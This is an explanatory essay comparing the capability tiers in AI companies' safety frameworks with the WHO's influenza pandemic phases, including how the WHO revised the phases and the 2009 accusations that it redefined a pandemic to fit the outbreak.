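# Capability Tiers in AI Safety Frameworks: Defining Them, Keeping Them Fixed and Attaching Probabilities

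## What are capability tiers, and why compare them with pandemic phases?

A safety framework is an AI company's policy on which model abilities would be dangerous enough to require stronger safeguards, and what those safeguards would be. The company describes each such ability in a sentence or a paragraph, called a capability threshold. A typical threshold covers models that could give real help to someone with an undergraduate science degree who wanted to make a biological weapon. Several thresholds in order of increasing danger form a series of tiers, and the higher a model's tier, the more tightly the company has to guard it.

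METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models for dangerous abilities, introduced the idea in 2023. Anthropic, the company that makes the Claude models, published the first such policy that September. Twelve developers had published one by the time of METR's later survey, *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies*.

The frameworks are built around what people in the field call if-then commitments, in which a company promises to put certain safeguards in place if a model reaches a certain capability. This form suited a year when experts disagreed widely about how fast AI would advance. Someone who expected dangerous models by 2025 and someone who expected none for decades could agree on the same commitment, because the second person didn't expect to have to act on it for decades. It also let a company put off expensive safeguards until a model needed them. But the safeguards are only required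 once someone decides that the model has reached the capability. In the three frameworks described below, the company itself makes that decision, usually with incomplete evidence and a product waiting to be released.

### Three frameworks at the end of 2026

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) reached version 3.4 in July, and Anthropic still listed that version as current on December 2. It has four thresholds: AI that can help with known kinds of chemical and biological weapons, AI that can help with new kinds, AI with enough access and independence to commit serious sabotage, and AI that can replace the company's researchers or dramatically speed up AI progress (the automated research threshold). For each threshold, Anthropic lists what it plans to do itself and what it thinks the whole industry should do, which it does not commit to doing alone. The tiers used to be the numbered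 AI Safety Levels (ASLs), but these are now only names for safeguards already in place, such as the filters and security controls of ASL-3.

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) has the simplest layout. It covers biology and chemistry, cybersecurity, and AI self-improvement, with two tiers in each, High and Critical. When OpenAI cut the list to two tiers, it explained that High is for abilities that could amplify existing routes to severe harm, and Critical is for abilities that could open unprecedented routes. High models need safeguards before release, and Critical models also need them during development. OpenAI was still applying this version in September 2026, although it had announced in August that it would develop the framework further.

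Google's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026), now at version 3.1, governs Google DeepMind's Gemini models. Google defines each of its main thresholds, called Critical Capability Levels (CCLs), as the smallest set of abilities a model would need to cause severe harm along some foreseeable path. Version 3.1 added a lower rank, the Tracked Capability Level, for harm that is significant but not severe. In *Google raises security to level 2+ for 3 types of dangerous AI*, Rijo (2026) counts five CCLs and two tracked levels. They cover weapons, cyberattacks, manipulation, and a joint domain of AI research and misalignment (the danger that a model pursues aims its makers did not intend). Staff begin a closer assessment when a model reaches an alert threshold set just below each CCL.

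The "then" in these if-then commitments is looser than the name suggests. Google leaves itself free to choose the specific safeguards when a model reaches the level. Anthropic found lists of required controls for future levels "overly rigid", and now describes the kind of argument a developer should be able to make that its systems are safe. Developers have a decent reason for this flexibility, since nobody knows today what will contain a model two generations from now. But it is hard to hold them to a commitment if they decide later what it requires.

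### Ranks without distances

Tiers of this kind form an ordinal scale, which ranks levels without giving the distances between them. The psychologist S. S. Stevens set out the standard account of such scales in 1946. He distinguished types of scale by how their levels can be renumbered without changing the information they carry. An ordinal scale allows any renumbering that keeps the order, so tiers 1, 2, 3 and 4 could also be labelled 1, 2, 3 and 91, or A, B, C and D.

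Numbered tiers rank models by danger but don't show how much more dangerous one tier is than the next. Suppose somebody could measure the yearly harm to expect from an unguarded model at each of four tiers. The results might be 1, 2, 3 and 4 in some unit of harm, or they might be 1, 2, 3 and 91, and both would fit the same ranking. The step from tier 3 to tier 4 is the same size as the step before it in the first case, and 88 times as large in the second. A company that reports a move from tier 2 to tier 3 therefore tells the public that the danger has increased, but not by how much.

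Averages fail for the same reason. Suppose one model is at tier 1 in biology and tier 4 in cybersecurity, and another is at tier 3 in both. The tier labels average 2.5 for the first model and 3 for the second, so the second looks worse. With the harms from the second list, the averages are 46 and 3, so the first looks worse. The models are the same in both calculations, so an "overall risk tier" calculated by averaging is an artefact of the numbering.

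Even that example assumed too much, because it treated tier 3 in biology and tier 3 in cybersecurity as equally dangerous. Nothing in the frameworks justifies this. OpenAI uses the words High and Critical in all three of its domains, but the harms under the same word aren't necessarily equal, and the definitions differ more in kind (old routes to harm for High, new ones for Critical) than in quantity. Comparing tiers across companies is even harder to justify. Google's level numbers don't even show which threshold is higher. Rijo lists two thresholds for AI research, both labelled "level 1", though the first is for a model that has substantially accelerated AI development and the second, which goes further, is for one that can fully automate the work of research teams.

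In 2025 Anthropic stopped using a single ladder for its thresholds, saying that they "do not naturally come grouped in discrete levels". Of its four current thresholds, only the two on weapons are clearly ranked relative to each other. The automated research threshold includes a quantity, a doubling in the rate of AI progress, but this does not measure how far that threshold is from the others.

An if-then commitment such as "at this tier or above, do the following" only requires the tiers to be in order. A company that wants to weigh safeguards against their drawbacks also needs to know how large the risk is at each tier. Google, for example, writes that mitigations should be "proportionate with expected impact of a model's risk", balancing safety with innovation. Ranks don't show the size of a risk, so in practice the people deciding have to judge it themselves.

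### Four things a company can change

Complaints that a company has "moved the goalposts" can refer to a change in the wording of a threshold, the test for it, the determination (the formal decision on whether a model has reached it) or the consequence of reaching it. Much of the argument about these frameworks goes wrong because people confuse these four kinds of change.

OpenAI's handling of its model Astra in the summer of 2026 shows all four elements. The wording is roughly that a model is Critical in cybersecurity if it can find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-defended systems without human help. The test was a set of internal evaluations and expert assessments. OpenAI made the determination in two steps. In *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026), dated August 7, the company concluded only that it could not rule out the Critical level. By September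 1, according to OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026), it had run more evaluations and believed that the model met the threshold.

The consequence started before the second step. OpenAI tightened its security controls in August and paused internal work on Astra that did not yet meet them. According to OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026), the company also stopped one kind of training on its latest models for two weeks and kept its largest planned run of that kind on hold. A separate security incident involving Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, was part of the reason. A finding of "cannot rule out" was enough to trigger these measures, so a determination need not be a plain yes or no.

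Anthropic's changelog has examples of the other elements moving, one at a time:

- The wording changed in July 2026, when Anthropic revised the automated research threshold. Steady or slowing progress would not now count, even if progress would have been far slower without AI tools.
- The test changed in 2024. Anthropic dropped evaluations specified in advance and required instead a positive case that a model was far enough from the threshold.
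- A consequence changed in the same 2024 revision. Until then, a model with a certain ability to copy itself and survive on its own would have triggered stronger safeguards; afterwards it triggered further testing and faster preparation.

The last of these is the easiest to miss. A reader who compared only the descriptions of dangerous abilities could think little had changed, even though the company now planned to respond differently to one of them. Google's procedure provides for one such adjustment. If a model reaches an alert threshold but staff judge that it is still far from the CCL and that the risk remains acceptable, Google may update the alert threshold. This may be sensible if the threshold was poorly set, but it also means that people who have just seen the result of a test can change the test.

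From here on, "redefinition after the fact" means changing a tier's wording, test or consequence once the case it would apply to is known or expected. This excludes determinations, because they should change when the evidence does, as OpenAI's did over Astra. But determinations can depend on subjective judgment. In February 2026 Anthropic determined that its model Claude Opus 4.6 did not cross the AI research threshold then in force. It added that ruling this out with confidence was becoming increasingly difficult and required assessments "more subjective than we would like". When a test is that subjective, a company that wants to avoid crossing a threshold has little need to change the wording.

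A change to a threshold can clarify, correct or relax it. Clarifying it means choosing between readings that the old text allowed. Correcting it means changing which cases it covers because the old text covered the wrong ones for its stated purpose. Relaxing it means letting through a case that the old text would have stopped, or attaching a weaker consequence to such a case. The first two terms describe the reason for a change, which companies prefer to talk about, and the third describes its effect. A single edit can therefore be both a correction and a relaxation.

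A workable way to check an edit is to compare the old and new texts and look for a model that would be treated differently under each. If there is none, the edit was at most a clarification. If the company would have had to act on some model under the old text but not under the new one, the edit relaxed the threshold, however good the explanation.

Anthropic's April 2026 edit to the automated research threshold shows how blurred the line between clarifying a threshold and changing it can get. On its public update page, Anthropic presented the edit as a clearer definition that did not significantly change the substance. It explained that readers had interpreted the phrase about doubling the rate of progress in two ways, and it specified which one it meant. In the policy's changelog, Anthropic described the April changes as "mostly clarificatory" but acknowledged that this one involved "some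 substantive changes" to better reflect its underlying intent. That makes the edit a correction by the definition above. Because Anthropic was correcting the text to match its own intent, outsiders had no independent way to check whether the two matched.

### The comparison with pandemic phases

The World Health Organization (WHO), the health agency of the United Nations, once used a similar scale. Its pandemic phases ranked how far a new influenza virus had progressed towards worldwide spread. Governments based plans and spending on the phases, and the WHO both defined them and announced which one the world had reached. In 2009, during the swine flu outbreak, critics accused the WHO of changing its definition of a pandemic to make the outbreak fit. The AI frameworks share the features that made this accusation possible: ranked levels, costly actions tied to them, and one body that both writes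 and applies the scale. The WHO's case is also older and has already led to inquiries and reforms.

The comparison fails at several points, most importantly because an AI company builds the model it classifies, while the WHO classified a virus that it had not created and could not own. Laboratories in many countries could isolate the virus, and doctors could count their patients, so critics had data with which to challenge the WHO. Until an AI model is released, only the company's staff and the outsiders it lets in can examine it. OpenAI said it would have government agencies and selected safety organisations test Astra. Anthropic requires outside review of its periodic Risk Reports when they cover a model past the automated research threshold and leave out important information, or when the trust that helps oversee the company asks for it. In both cases the company controls much of the access.

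Unlike the WHO, an AI company profits from releasing what it rates, and a high rating can be costly. OpenAI estimated that its new monitoring alone added roughly 20% to the computing cost of the model use it covered. The WHO was suspected in 2009 of sounding the alarm too readily, whereas the obvious worry with AI companies is that they will sound it late or not at all. They probably also have some incentive to give high ratings, since announcing that a model is dangerously capable also advertises it. The top tier doesn't keep a model off the market, either. OpenAI released Astra on September 3, two days after designating it Critical, with strengthened protections. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) described it as the most capable model the company had ever broadly deployed.

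A phase and a threshold also describe different sorts of fact. Sustained spread of a virus is an event that people can observe. A capability threshold concerns what a model could do in the hands of someone who tries hard enough, so testers who fail to draw out an ability have not shown that it is absent. Google concedes that others may put significantly more effort into drawing out a model's abilities than it puts into assessing the risk. But the company can stop training a model or withhold it, a kind of control that neither the WHO nor any other health agency had over a virus.

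Finally, the WHO had no competitors with scales of their own. Anthropic says it doesn't bind itself to its recommendations for the industry because of competition. If careful developers paused alone, the least careful would set the pace. Google may consider the abilities and safeguards of other publicly available models when it decides whether the remaining risk from its own model is acceptable. If a rival has already released a similar model with few protections, Google can judge that its own release adds little risk. The same capability can then require less protection than it would have a year earlier, even if the wording of the threshold hasn't changed.

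## How did the WHO define its pandemic phases, and how did it revise them up to 2009?

An influenza pandemic begins when a flu virus from animals, to which most people have no immunity, starts to pass easily from person to person. Virologists sort these viruses into subtypes, such as H5N1 and H1N1, named after two surface proteins. The WHO first published its pandemic phases in April 1999, as planning guidance for governments, and revised them in March 2005 and April 2009.

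| Version | Phases | What the upper phases required | What countries were meant to do |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1999 | Phase 0, with three preparedness levels, then phases 1 to 5 | Phase 1 (start of a pandemic): several outbreaks in at least one country, spread to others, and serious illness and death likely in some part of the population. Phase 2: epidemics in many countries, spreading region by region | Take preparatory steps at level 2; start the national response at phase 1 |
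| 2005 | Six | Phase 4: small clusters, with limited and highly localised spread between people. Phase 5: larger clusters, still localised. Phase 6: increased and sustained transmission in the general population | Contain or delay the virus at phases 4 and 5; reduce the impact at phase 6 |
| 2009 | Six, plus periods after the peak | Phase 4: verified spread between people that can sustain community-level outbreaks. Phase 5: sustained community-level outbreaks in at least two countries of one WHO region. Phase 6: the same in at least one more country, in another region | Rapid containment at phase 4; carry out national plans at phases 5 and 6 |

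The phase numbers meant different things in different versions. In 1999, phase 1 meant that a pandemic had started, but in 2005 it meant that nobody had detected a new flu subtype in people. The later phases of the 1999 plan weren't in order of danger. Phase 3 was the end of the first wave, phase 4 a later wave, and phase 5 the end of the pandemic.

### The 1999 and 2005 versions

The WHO wrote the first version of its pandemic phases with two false alarms in mind. In 1976 a swine flu virus killed a recruit at a military training camp in the United States. The government began a mass vaccination campaign, but the virus never spread beyond the camp. In 1997 the bird flu H5N1 infected people in Hong Kong, and the infections stopped after officials had the chickens in markets and farms destroyed.

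WHO's *Influenza Pandemic Plan* (1999) set preparedness levels for human infections with a new influenza subtype. Level 1 covered a single human infection and level 2 covered two or more. Level 3 required clear spread from person to person, with at least one outbreak lasting two weeks or more. These levels let the WHO report a new virus and begin precautions "without creating unnecessary panic". No outbreak of this kind was under way when the plan appeared.

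The H5N1 bird flu virus returned in 2003, and by 2005 it had persisted in Asian poultry and repeatedly infected people, some of whom died. The WHO's 1999 plan had no separate step for a dangerous virus that was still mainly in animals. It also didn't allow for two threats at different stages, as in 2004, when poultry in Canada and Asia had different bird flu viruses. The control of SARS, a new respiratory disease, in 2003 had also suggested that fast, coordinated action might contain a flu virus early, or at least delay its spread.

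WHO (2005) therefore placed five of its six phases before a pandemic. According to *WHO issues new plan for pandemic flu preparedness*, a report from CIDRAP, an infectious disease centre at the University of Minnesota, the world already appeared to be in the new phase 3 because of H5N1. The WHO had thus revised its scale while already facing H5N1, which comes close to redefinition after the fact (defined earlier), although its stated aim was to act sooner against such a virus.

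The 2005 revision, made four years before the swine flu outbreak, also removed severity as a condition for declaring a pandemic. Under the 1999 plan, the WHO could declare one only if disease patterns showed that "serious morbidity and mortality" were likely in at least one part of the population. The 2005 definition of phase 6 mentioned only transmission. A footnote still listed severity among several factors that officials might weigh when choosing between phases 3, 4 and 5. A new subtype that spread everywhere but made few people seriously ill would therefore have counted as a pandemic under the 2005 definition, though not under the 1999 plan.

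### What changed in the 2009 criteria

The WHO divides the world into six regions, such as Europe and the Americas. Under the 2009 criteria, phase 6 required sustained community-level outbreaks in at least three countries across two regions. Phase 5 required them in two countries of the same region. Phase 4 had no minimum number of countries, so qualifying spread in one place was enough.

WHO's *Pandemic influenza preparedness and response* (2009) described the new phases as "more precise, and based upon observable phenomena". This was mostly fair. Officials using the 2005 phases had to judge whether a virus was becoming better adapted to humans. They could now count countries and regions instead, although they still had to decide which outbreaks were "sustained" and "community-level". By 18 May 2009, Japan, Spain and the United Kingdom had each reported more than 100 laboratory-confirmed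 cases of the new H1N1 virus, and the WHO was still at phase 5. Case counts alone could not establish whether these outbreaks met the criteria, because travellers had often brought the infection home with them.

The counting rule also had a gap. Suppose the virus had caused sustained outbreaks in six countries, one in each WHO region. Phase 5 would not have applied, because it required at least two affected countries in the same region. Phase 6 wouldn't have applied either, because it required everything in phase 5 and more. Under a literal reading, the world would have stayed at phase 4 despite outbreaks in every region. The WHO probably wouldn't have followed its own text that far, but a rule based on exact counts can exclude cases it was meant to cover.

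The WHO kept six phases so that countries could fit the new recommendations into their existing plans. By May 2007 nearly all member states had a plan written to the 2005 guidance. But the same numbers now covered different events:

- Small clusters with limited spread between people had been phase 4. They now belonged in phase 3, so a national plan that called for action "at phase 4" would start later than its authors intended.
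- Sustained transmission in the general population of a single country met the 2005 wording of phase 6. In 2009 it met only phase 4.
- In 2005 the virus had to belong to a subtype that had not circulated in people for at least several decades. In 2009 it could be any animal flu virus, or any reassortant (a virus with genes from several others) of animal and human strains.

The second change made phase 6 harder to reach. The third made it easier, and mattered most for the virus that arrived that spring. That virus was a new reassortant, but its subtype, H1N1, was already common in people. The WHO's guidance mentions a drug-resistant H1N1 strain that spread through much of the northern hemisphere in 2008. It is therefore doubtful whether the new virus fitted the 2005 wording, though it easily fitted the 2009 wording.

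### Did the text or the virus come first?

The 2009 guidance has an annex on how the WHO revised it. A committee of outside experts later reconstructed the early weeks of the outbreak in WHO's *Strengthening Response to Pandemics and Other Public-Health Emergencies* (2011). Together they give this order of events:

- **November 2007:** The WHO convened the first working group, which created five task forces.
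- **May 2008:** A consultation in Geneva reached general consensus on the main recommendations.
- **October to November 2008:** The WHO opened the draft to public comment for a month and received more than 600 comments.
- **February to April 2009:** Staff took the text through internal clearance.
- **23 April 2009:** Laboratories in Canada and the United States found that patients in Mexico and children in California had the same new virus.
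- **25 April 2009:** The WHO posted the guidance on its website. On the same day its Emergency Committee, a panel of outside experts, met for the first time.
- **27 and 29 April 2009:** The WHO moved to phase 4 and then to phase 5.

The WHO declared phase 6 on 11 June, according to *The Historical and Epidemiological Events that Preceded and Accompanied the Adjustment* (2023), a preprint on the WHO's changes of wording. The preprint dates the guidance to 26 April, based on a Google search. The committee's date of 25 April is probably more accurate, since its members had access to internal WHO documents.

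The WHO began the revision 17 months before the guidance appeared, so the swine flu outbreak cannot have prompted it. H5N1 was a large part of the reason, having infected more than 400 people by the time the guidance came out. The WHO also cited new studies of past pandemics, stockpiles of antiviral drugs that hadn't existed in 2005, and the International Health Regulations, a treaty on cross-border health threats that had come into force in 2007.

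The dates leave a small possibility that the WHO edited the criteria in response to swine flu in the last days before publication. The first cases occurred in Mexico in February and early March, while the text was in clearance, but doctors took them for the end of the ordinary flu season, and nobody identified the virus until mid-April. One could check for a late edit by comparing the published phases with the draft of October 2008. The annex gives some reason to doubt such an edit, since the WHO wrote there that none of the public comments it discussed had significantly affected the recommendations.

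The WHO applied its 2009 phase definitions within days of releasing the final text, while governments' national plans still followed the 2005 version. On 25 April the Emergency Committee advised that the outbreak was a public health emergency of international concern (PHEIC), the formal alert under the International Health Regulations, but that the phase should stay at 3. The WHO's Director-General, Margaret Chan, declared the emergency that day. Four days later she and the committee's officers agreed that phase 5 had technically been reached, because the virus was spreading between people in two countries of one region. The WHO review shows that this test came from the 2009 version, which governments had been able to read in its final form for four days.

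### Spread and severity

The 2009 criteria covered where a virus was spreading and whether it could keep spreading, but not how ill it made people. The WHO estimates that the 1918 flu killed 2–3% of those who fell ill and between 20 and 50 million people in all, while the 1968 flu killed less than 0.2% of those who fell ill and between one and four million people in all. Both would count as phase 6 because they spread around the world, although the 1918 flu was at least ten times as likely to kill someone who fell ill.

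The WHO planned to report severity separately from the phases, on a three-point scale of mild, intermediate and severe, to help governments decide whether disruptive measures were worthwhile. But it attached its lists of recommended actions to the phases, and it advised caution in linking a global severity rating directly to national action. Governments therefore had a detailed list of actions to take when the virus reached another region, but much less guidance on how to respond when it turned out to be mild.

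Putting spread first was practical because laboratories can confirm within days that a virus has reached a new country, while a reliable death rate takes longer, especially if mild cases go uncounted. The WHO expected severity to be difficult to assess early, and countries might have lost time they needed to prepare if the phases had depended on that assessment. Still, many readers would have assumed that a pandemic was a deadly event. The WHO's own website suggested this until May 2009, when staff removed a sentence about "enormous numbers of deaths and illness".

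### The probability labels

The 2009 guidance did attach probabilities to the phases, in words. A column headed "Estimated probability of pandemic" had these entries:

| Phase | Estimated probability of pandemic |
|---|---|
| 1 to 3 | "Uncertain" |
| 4 | "Medium to high" |
| 5 | "High to certain" |
| 6 | "Pandemic in progress" |

The WHO gave no percentages and no period within which the pandemic was supposed to start. "High" fits both phase 4 and phase 5, so a government that heard only this word could not tell which phase it was in. The entry for phase 6 isn't a probability. The WHO defined a pandemic by how widely the disease spread, so even "certain" did not indicate how many people would die.

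Elsewhere in the guidance, the WHO seemed less sure that the phases tracked probability. It wrote that they "only loosely correspond to pandemic risk" and that it had not developed them as an epidemiological prediction. Yet it also called phase 5 "a strong signal that a pandemic is imminent", which most readers would take as a prediction. Chan was more careful when she announced phase 4 on 27 April, telling the public that a pandemic had become more likely but was not inevitable, and that the WHO might go back to phase 3.

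### What followed from phase 6

On paper, the step from phase 5 to phase 6 changed little, because the WHO gave both phases the same list of actions. Affected countries were to carry out their national plans. The list included suspending school classes, adjusting working hours, distributing antiviral drugs, preparing for mass vaccination and the instruction to "Implement vaccine procurement plans". Countries that the virus had not yet reached were to finish their preparations. International Business Times' *WHO guidance to countries on flu pandemics*, a news report from the time, also described the call to implement national plans as applying to both phases.

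Vaccine development didn't have to wait for phase 6 either. Factories that make seasonal flu vaccine have to switch production to make a pandemic one, and the WHO had arranged to start deciding on that switch independently of any phase change. On 27 April 2009, the Emergency Committee advised the WHO to help develop a vaccine against the new virus while seasonal production continued. In May, Chan and the United Nations Secretary-General met about 30 drug manufacturers to discuss poorer countries' access to vaccines.

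According to *The Historical and Epidemiological Events that Preceded and Accompanied the Adjustment*, contracts between various governments and the makers of vaccines and antiviral drugs came into force with the declaration of 11 June. The evidence is thin, since the claim is a single sentence that gives no governments or contract terms, and the preprint's broader argument is for treating infections with methods that include traditional Chinese remedies. If the claim is right, the costliest consequence of phase 6 came from these contracts and not from the WHO's guidance.

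A contract of this kind would have taken effect however mild the virus was, because phase 6 measured only spread. Any change in the WHO's wording could also have changed what triggered the contract. A government that signed before 25 April 2009 and named phase 6 as the trigger had agreed to buy vaccine under the 2005 definition, but the WHO declared phase 6 under the new one.

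## Did the WHO change the definition of a pandemic in 2009 to fit the outbreak?

WHO officials used the phase criteria to decide whether a pandemic had begun, and they did not change those criteria between 25 April and 11 June 2009, even though several governments wanted them to make phase 6 harder to reach. Critics who accused the WHO of changing its definition of a pandemic usually pointed to a sentence on its website, which officials did not use for that decision. Staff deleted the sentence on 4 May, eleven days after laboratories matched the virus in Mexico to the one in California and about five weeks before the WHO declared a pandemic. They gave no notice on the page, and the WHO later played down how long the sentence had been there.

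### Six weeks at phase 5

The WHO went from phase 3 to phase 5 in late April, then waited six weeks before declaring phase 6. Most of the dates below come from the WHO review committee, and the Mexican figures come from a University of Pittsburgh lecture. Peter Sandman (2009), a risk communication specialist, records the 22 May announcement.

| Date in 2009 | Event |
|---|---|
| 29 April | The WHO moves to phase 5 |
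| 2 May | Mexico cuts its count of suspected swine flu deaths from 176 to 101 |
| 4 May | WHO staff delete "enormous numbers of deaths and illness" from a web page |
| 5 May | Staff add that pandemics can be mild or severe |
| 11 May | The WHO writes that, outside Mexico, the virus tends to cause very mild illness in otherwise healthy people |
| 18 May | The World Health Assembly, the yearly meeting of the WHO's member states, opens in Geneva |
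| 22 May | The WHO announces that it will reconsider its definition of a pandemic |
| 5 June | The Emergency Committee reviews reports on severity from the WHO's regions |
| 9 June | The count reaches 26,563 confirmed cases in 73 countries |
| 11 June | The Emergency Committee unanimously advises phase 6, and Chan declares a pandemic of "moderate" severity |

### The deleted sentence

The WHO's web page had described an influenza pandemic as a new virus causing epidemics worldwide, with enormous numbers of deaths. But by early May, WHO officials were telling the public that the phases measured spread, not severity. A CNN reporter pointed out the description, and a WHO spokeswoman, Natalie Boudou, called back to say it was a mistake and the WHO had taken it down. According to CNN's *When a pandemic isn't a pandemic* (2009), she added that the old text "paints a rather bleak picture and could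 be very scary".

Sources differ on when the WHO removed the sentence, but it was almost certainly 4 May. CNN reported that the sentence was online until that Monday morning, and the review committee gives the same day. *The Historical and Epidemiological Events that Preceded and Accompanied the Adjustment* also says the old text was gone by that evening. The writer Mark Honigsbaum dates the change to 29 April, which can't be right if a reporter could still read the sentence the following week. The committee dates the replacement text to 5 May and the preprint dates it to 6 May, though the later date may only be the day a web archive copied the page.

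The committee instead attributes the edit to a regular review, in which the WHO's web manager found two pages that treated any pandemic as if it would be an H5N1 one. CNN's version is more convincing because it appeared the same day and quotes the WHO's spokeswoman, though a review may also have been under way when the reporter called. Either way, the WHO was removing a contradiction between its website and its public statements. That was an innocent reason, but someone who saw only the before and after versions of the page could not have known it.

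### The accusation and the defence

Press criticism of the WHO began in July 2009. In December the Council of Europe, an organisation of European states separate from the European Union, called for an investigation, and its parliamentary assembly took up the resulting report in June 2010. According to Peter Doshi's *The elusive definition of pandemic influenza* (2011), the central charge was that the WHO had changed its definition so that it could declare a pandemic without showing that the disease was severe, and the Council cited the edit of 4 May as evidence. The report also criticised a waste of public resources, according to CIDRAP's *BMJ, European group criticize WHO pandemic actions*.

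A blunter version had already spread online. Bulatlat (2010), a Philippine news site, wrote that the WHO "had to redefine the word". According to the site, the WHO gave its highest rating a month later to a disease that had killed 144 people, whereas the mildest pandemic of the twentieth century had killed a million.

The BMJ, a British medical journal, raised a possible motive that June. Cohen and Carter (2010), in *WHO and the pandemic flu “conspiracies”*, reported that key scientists advising the WHO on pandemic planning had done paid work for drug companies that stood to gain from the guidance. The WHO had never publicly disclosed this. According to Fierce Pharma's *WHO hits back over H1N1 conflict of interest claims*, Roche and GlaxoSmithKline, which make antiviral drugs, had paid three scientists who helped prepare guidelines in 2004 that included the use of such drugs. The BMJ's editor,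 Fiona Godlee, objected in *Conflicts of interest and pandemic flu* to the "secret" committee that had advised Chan on a declaration tied to costly vaccine contracts.

These were real conflicts of interest, and the WHO should have disclosed them. They don't show that anyone gave different advice because of the money. Medical Xpress (2010) noted that Cohen and Carter suggested such an influence "without providing direct evidence". The 2004 guidelines also have little bearing on the criteria for phase 6, or on a web page that staff edited five years later.

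Chan denied that commercial interests had entered her decision even "for one second". The WHO insisted that it had not changed the definition. It said that the formal definitions were in its preparedness guidelines, that phase 6 depended on spread, and that severity had never been a condition. The Independent's *Billions wasted on swine flu pandemic that never came* reports that a spokesman also called the old text an error on a single web page about bird flu.

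The WHO was right about the criteria in force in 2009 and the 2005 version, but wrong about the 1999 plan, which included a severity condition. The WHO dropped that condition in 2005, four years before the outbreak.

### Doshi's two kinds of definition

Doshi, then at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, argued that both sides were partly right because they were talking about different texts. In his view, the WHO had never formally defined pandemic influenza. It had phase definitions, which were the working criteria for declaring a pandemic, and public descriptions of what a pandemic was like. The deleted sentence was one of these descriptions. Chan declared phase 6 because the virus was causing community-level outbreaks in at least two WHO regions, and she could have done so with the old sentence still online. The deletion therefore wasn't a redefinition after the fact in the sense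 used here, because it didn't change any wording, test or consequence that officials applied.

But the WHO understated how prominent the description was. A WHO press release said the document had been on its website "for some months". Doshi found that the sentence had been at the top of the WHO's pandemic preparedness home page for more than six years. It was there by February 2003, when doctors knew of only 18 human cases of H5N1, so the WHO can't easily blame it on the later alarm about bird flu. The WHO had also described pandemics in similar terms in its policy documents, and in 2005 it warned the public that "large numbers of deaths will occur", so people who had followed its advice before 2009 had good reason to think that a pandemic meant a catastrophe.

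Doshi also identified a change in the WHO's criteria between 2005 and 2009 that could have affected the outcome. Chan defended the declaration by saying that the WHO had applied clear criteria that were "hard to bend". But Doshi, citing an earlier article by Gross, concluded that the swine flu virus would not have qualified under the 2005 guidelines because it was not a new subtype. Critics would have had a better case with this change than with the deleted sentence. However, the change came from a revision that the WHO had begun in 2007, so it is weak evidence that anyone fitted the text to the outbreak.

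Doshi's remaining objection was to the criteria themselves. Governments had separate plans for pandemics because they expected a pandemic to need a different response from seasonal flu. He argued that if a mild virus can qualify, it is hard to see why the separate plans exist. Barnett (2011), in *Pandemic influenza and its definitional implications*, agreed that the choice between spread and severity matters in practice, because it affects what planners prepare for. In 2009 the WHO was measuring spread, while many governments had planned for a virus as deadly as H5N1, and this mismatch would have caused trouble even if the definition on the WHO's website had stayed the same.

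### What the Fineberg committee found

The WHO convened the review committee in 2010 under Harvey Fineberg, who had co-written a review of the American swine flu affair of 1976. The committee's independence was open to question. IP-Watch's *Possible WHO Industry Conflict on Pandemic Flu Under Investigation* (2010) relayed a complaint from the BMJ investigation that 13 of the 29 reviewers already belonged to the International Health Regulations system that had managed the response. John Mackenzie, who chaired the Emergency Committee during the outbreak, was at first one of the reviewers but had to resign. Still, the reviewers held their hearings in public, questioned critics, including Godlee, and had access to internal minutes and confidential vaccine agreements.

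They found no evidence of wrongdoing, and no evidence that commercial interests had influenced the WHO's decisions or tried to. In their account, the WHO delayed declaring phase 6 until it could no longer deny sustained spread in several regions. A body that wanted to trigger vaccine contracts would have had no reason to wait.

The reviewers also wrote to the Emergency Committee's 15 members, and eight of them replied, along with one adviser. Some thought the WHO had declared phase 6 too late, and none thought it had done so too early. They had advised on the decision they were judging, so their answers are weaker evidence than the delay itself, which anyone can check against the published case counts.

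The review committee was harsher about conflicts of interest, concluding that the WHO had lacked a sound procedure for disclosing and handling them. Five members of the Emergency Committee and an adviser had declared possible conflicts, and the WHO had judged none serious enough to exclude anyone. It published the names and interests only on 10 August 2010, when it declared the pandemic over. Some members had paid consultancies with vaccine makers, and others worked for institutions that received industry money, according to People's Health Movement's *WHO reveals H1N1 committee's links with big pharma*.

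The WHO had kept the members' names secret to protect them from outside pressure. Mackenzie defended this, recalling how companies and governments had pressed the WHO's advisers during SARS. Of the nine people who answered the reviewers, five favored disclosure and four opposed it. The reviewers decided that the WHO should have published the names from the start. Secrecy might suit a panel that meets for a day, but this one served for more than a year, and the secrecy fed the suspicion that the WHO had something to hide. They also faulted Chan for consulting only three members before the move to phase 5.

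The reviewers found the phase structure "needlessly complex", with more stages than distinct responses. Phases 5 and 6, for example, shared a list of actions, so the step between them, which governments argued over in May 2009, mattered mainly to the public and to anyone with a contract that named phase 6. The reviewers also thought the phases leading up to a pandemic were more useful for planning than for managing an outbreak.

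The reviewers wrote that the WHO had "invited suspicion of a surreptitious shift in definition" by altering its web page without explanation. The WHO then took almost five months to respond to the allegation that it was rushing to phase 6 to benefit drug companies. But the reviewers also found that none of the three versions of the guidance had explicitly made severity a required element of a pandemic. That finding is hard to reconcile with the 1999 condition about serious illness and death, which they quote in the same report.

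### Governments wanted a higher bar

As the outbreak grew, the strongest demand for a new definition came from governments that did not want the WHO to declare a pandemic. China, Britain and Japan were among them, according to WVIA's *Countries Clamor For New 'Pandemic' Definition* (2009), a report by the American broadcaster NPR. Some governments, worried about travel, trade and public anxiety, argued that a pandemic should mean the worldwide spread of an unusually severe disease. Mackenzie later recalled that several countries at the World Health Assembly had made "quite an impassioned plea" against moving to phase 6 without good evidence of sustained transmission in other countries.

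Japan was the crucial case because sustained outbreaks there would have put the virus in a second WHO region. By 21 May the country had at least 259 cases, up from four less than a week earlier. Most were schoolchildren or their relatives, but cases with no link to them had begun to appear. That day Chan gave a new reason for waiting. The virus, she said, was not spreading in the Southern Hemisphere as it had in North America. The evidence from Japan may still have been too thin to meet the phase 6 criteria, but those criteria required sustained outbreaks in a country in another WHO region, not spread in the Southern Hemisphere.

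On 22 May the WHO promised to reconsider the definition. Doshi writes that it briefly considered adding a severity index to the phases but decided that this was too complex. PAHO, its regional office for the Americas, still told readers in *Facts About the Definition of the Pandemic Influenza (H1N1) 2009* that the WHO was working to bring severity into the definition. Chan nevertheless declared phase 6 under the criteria published in April.

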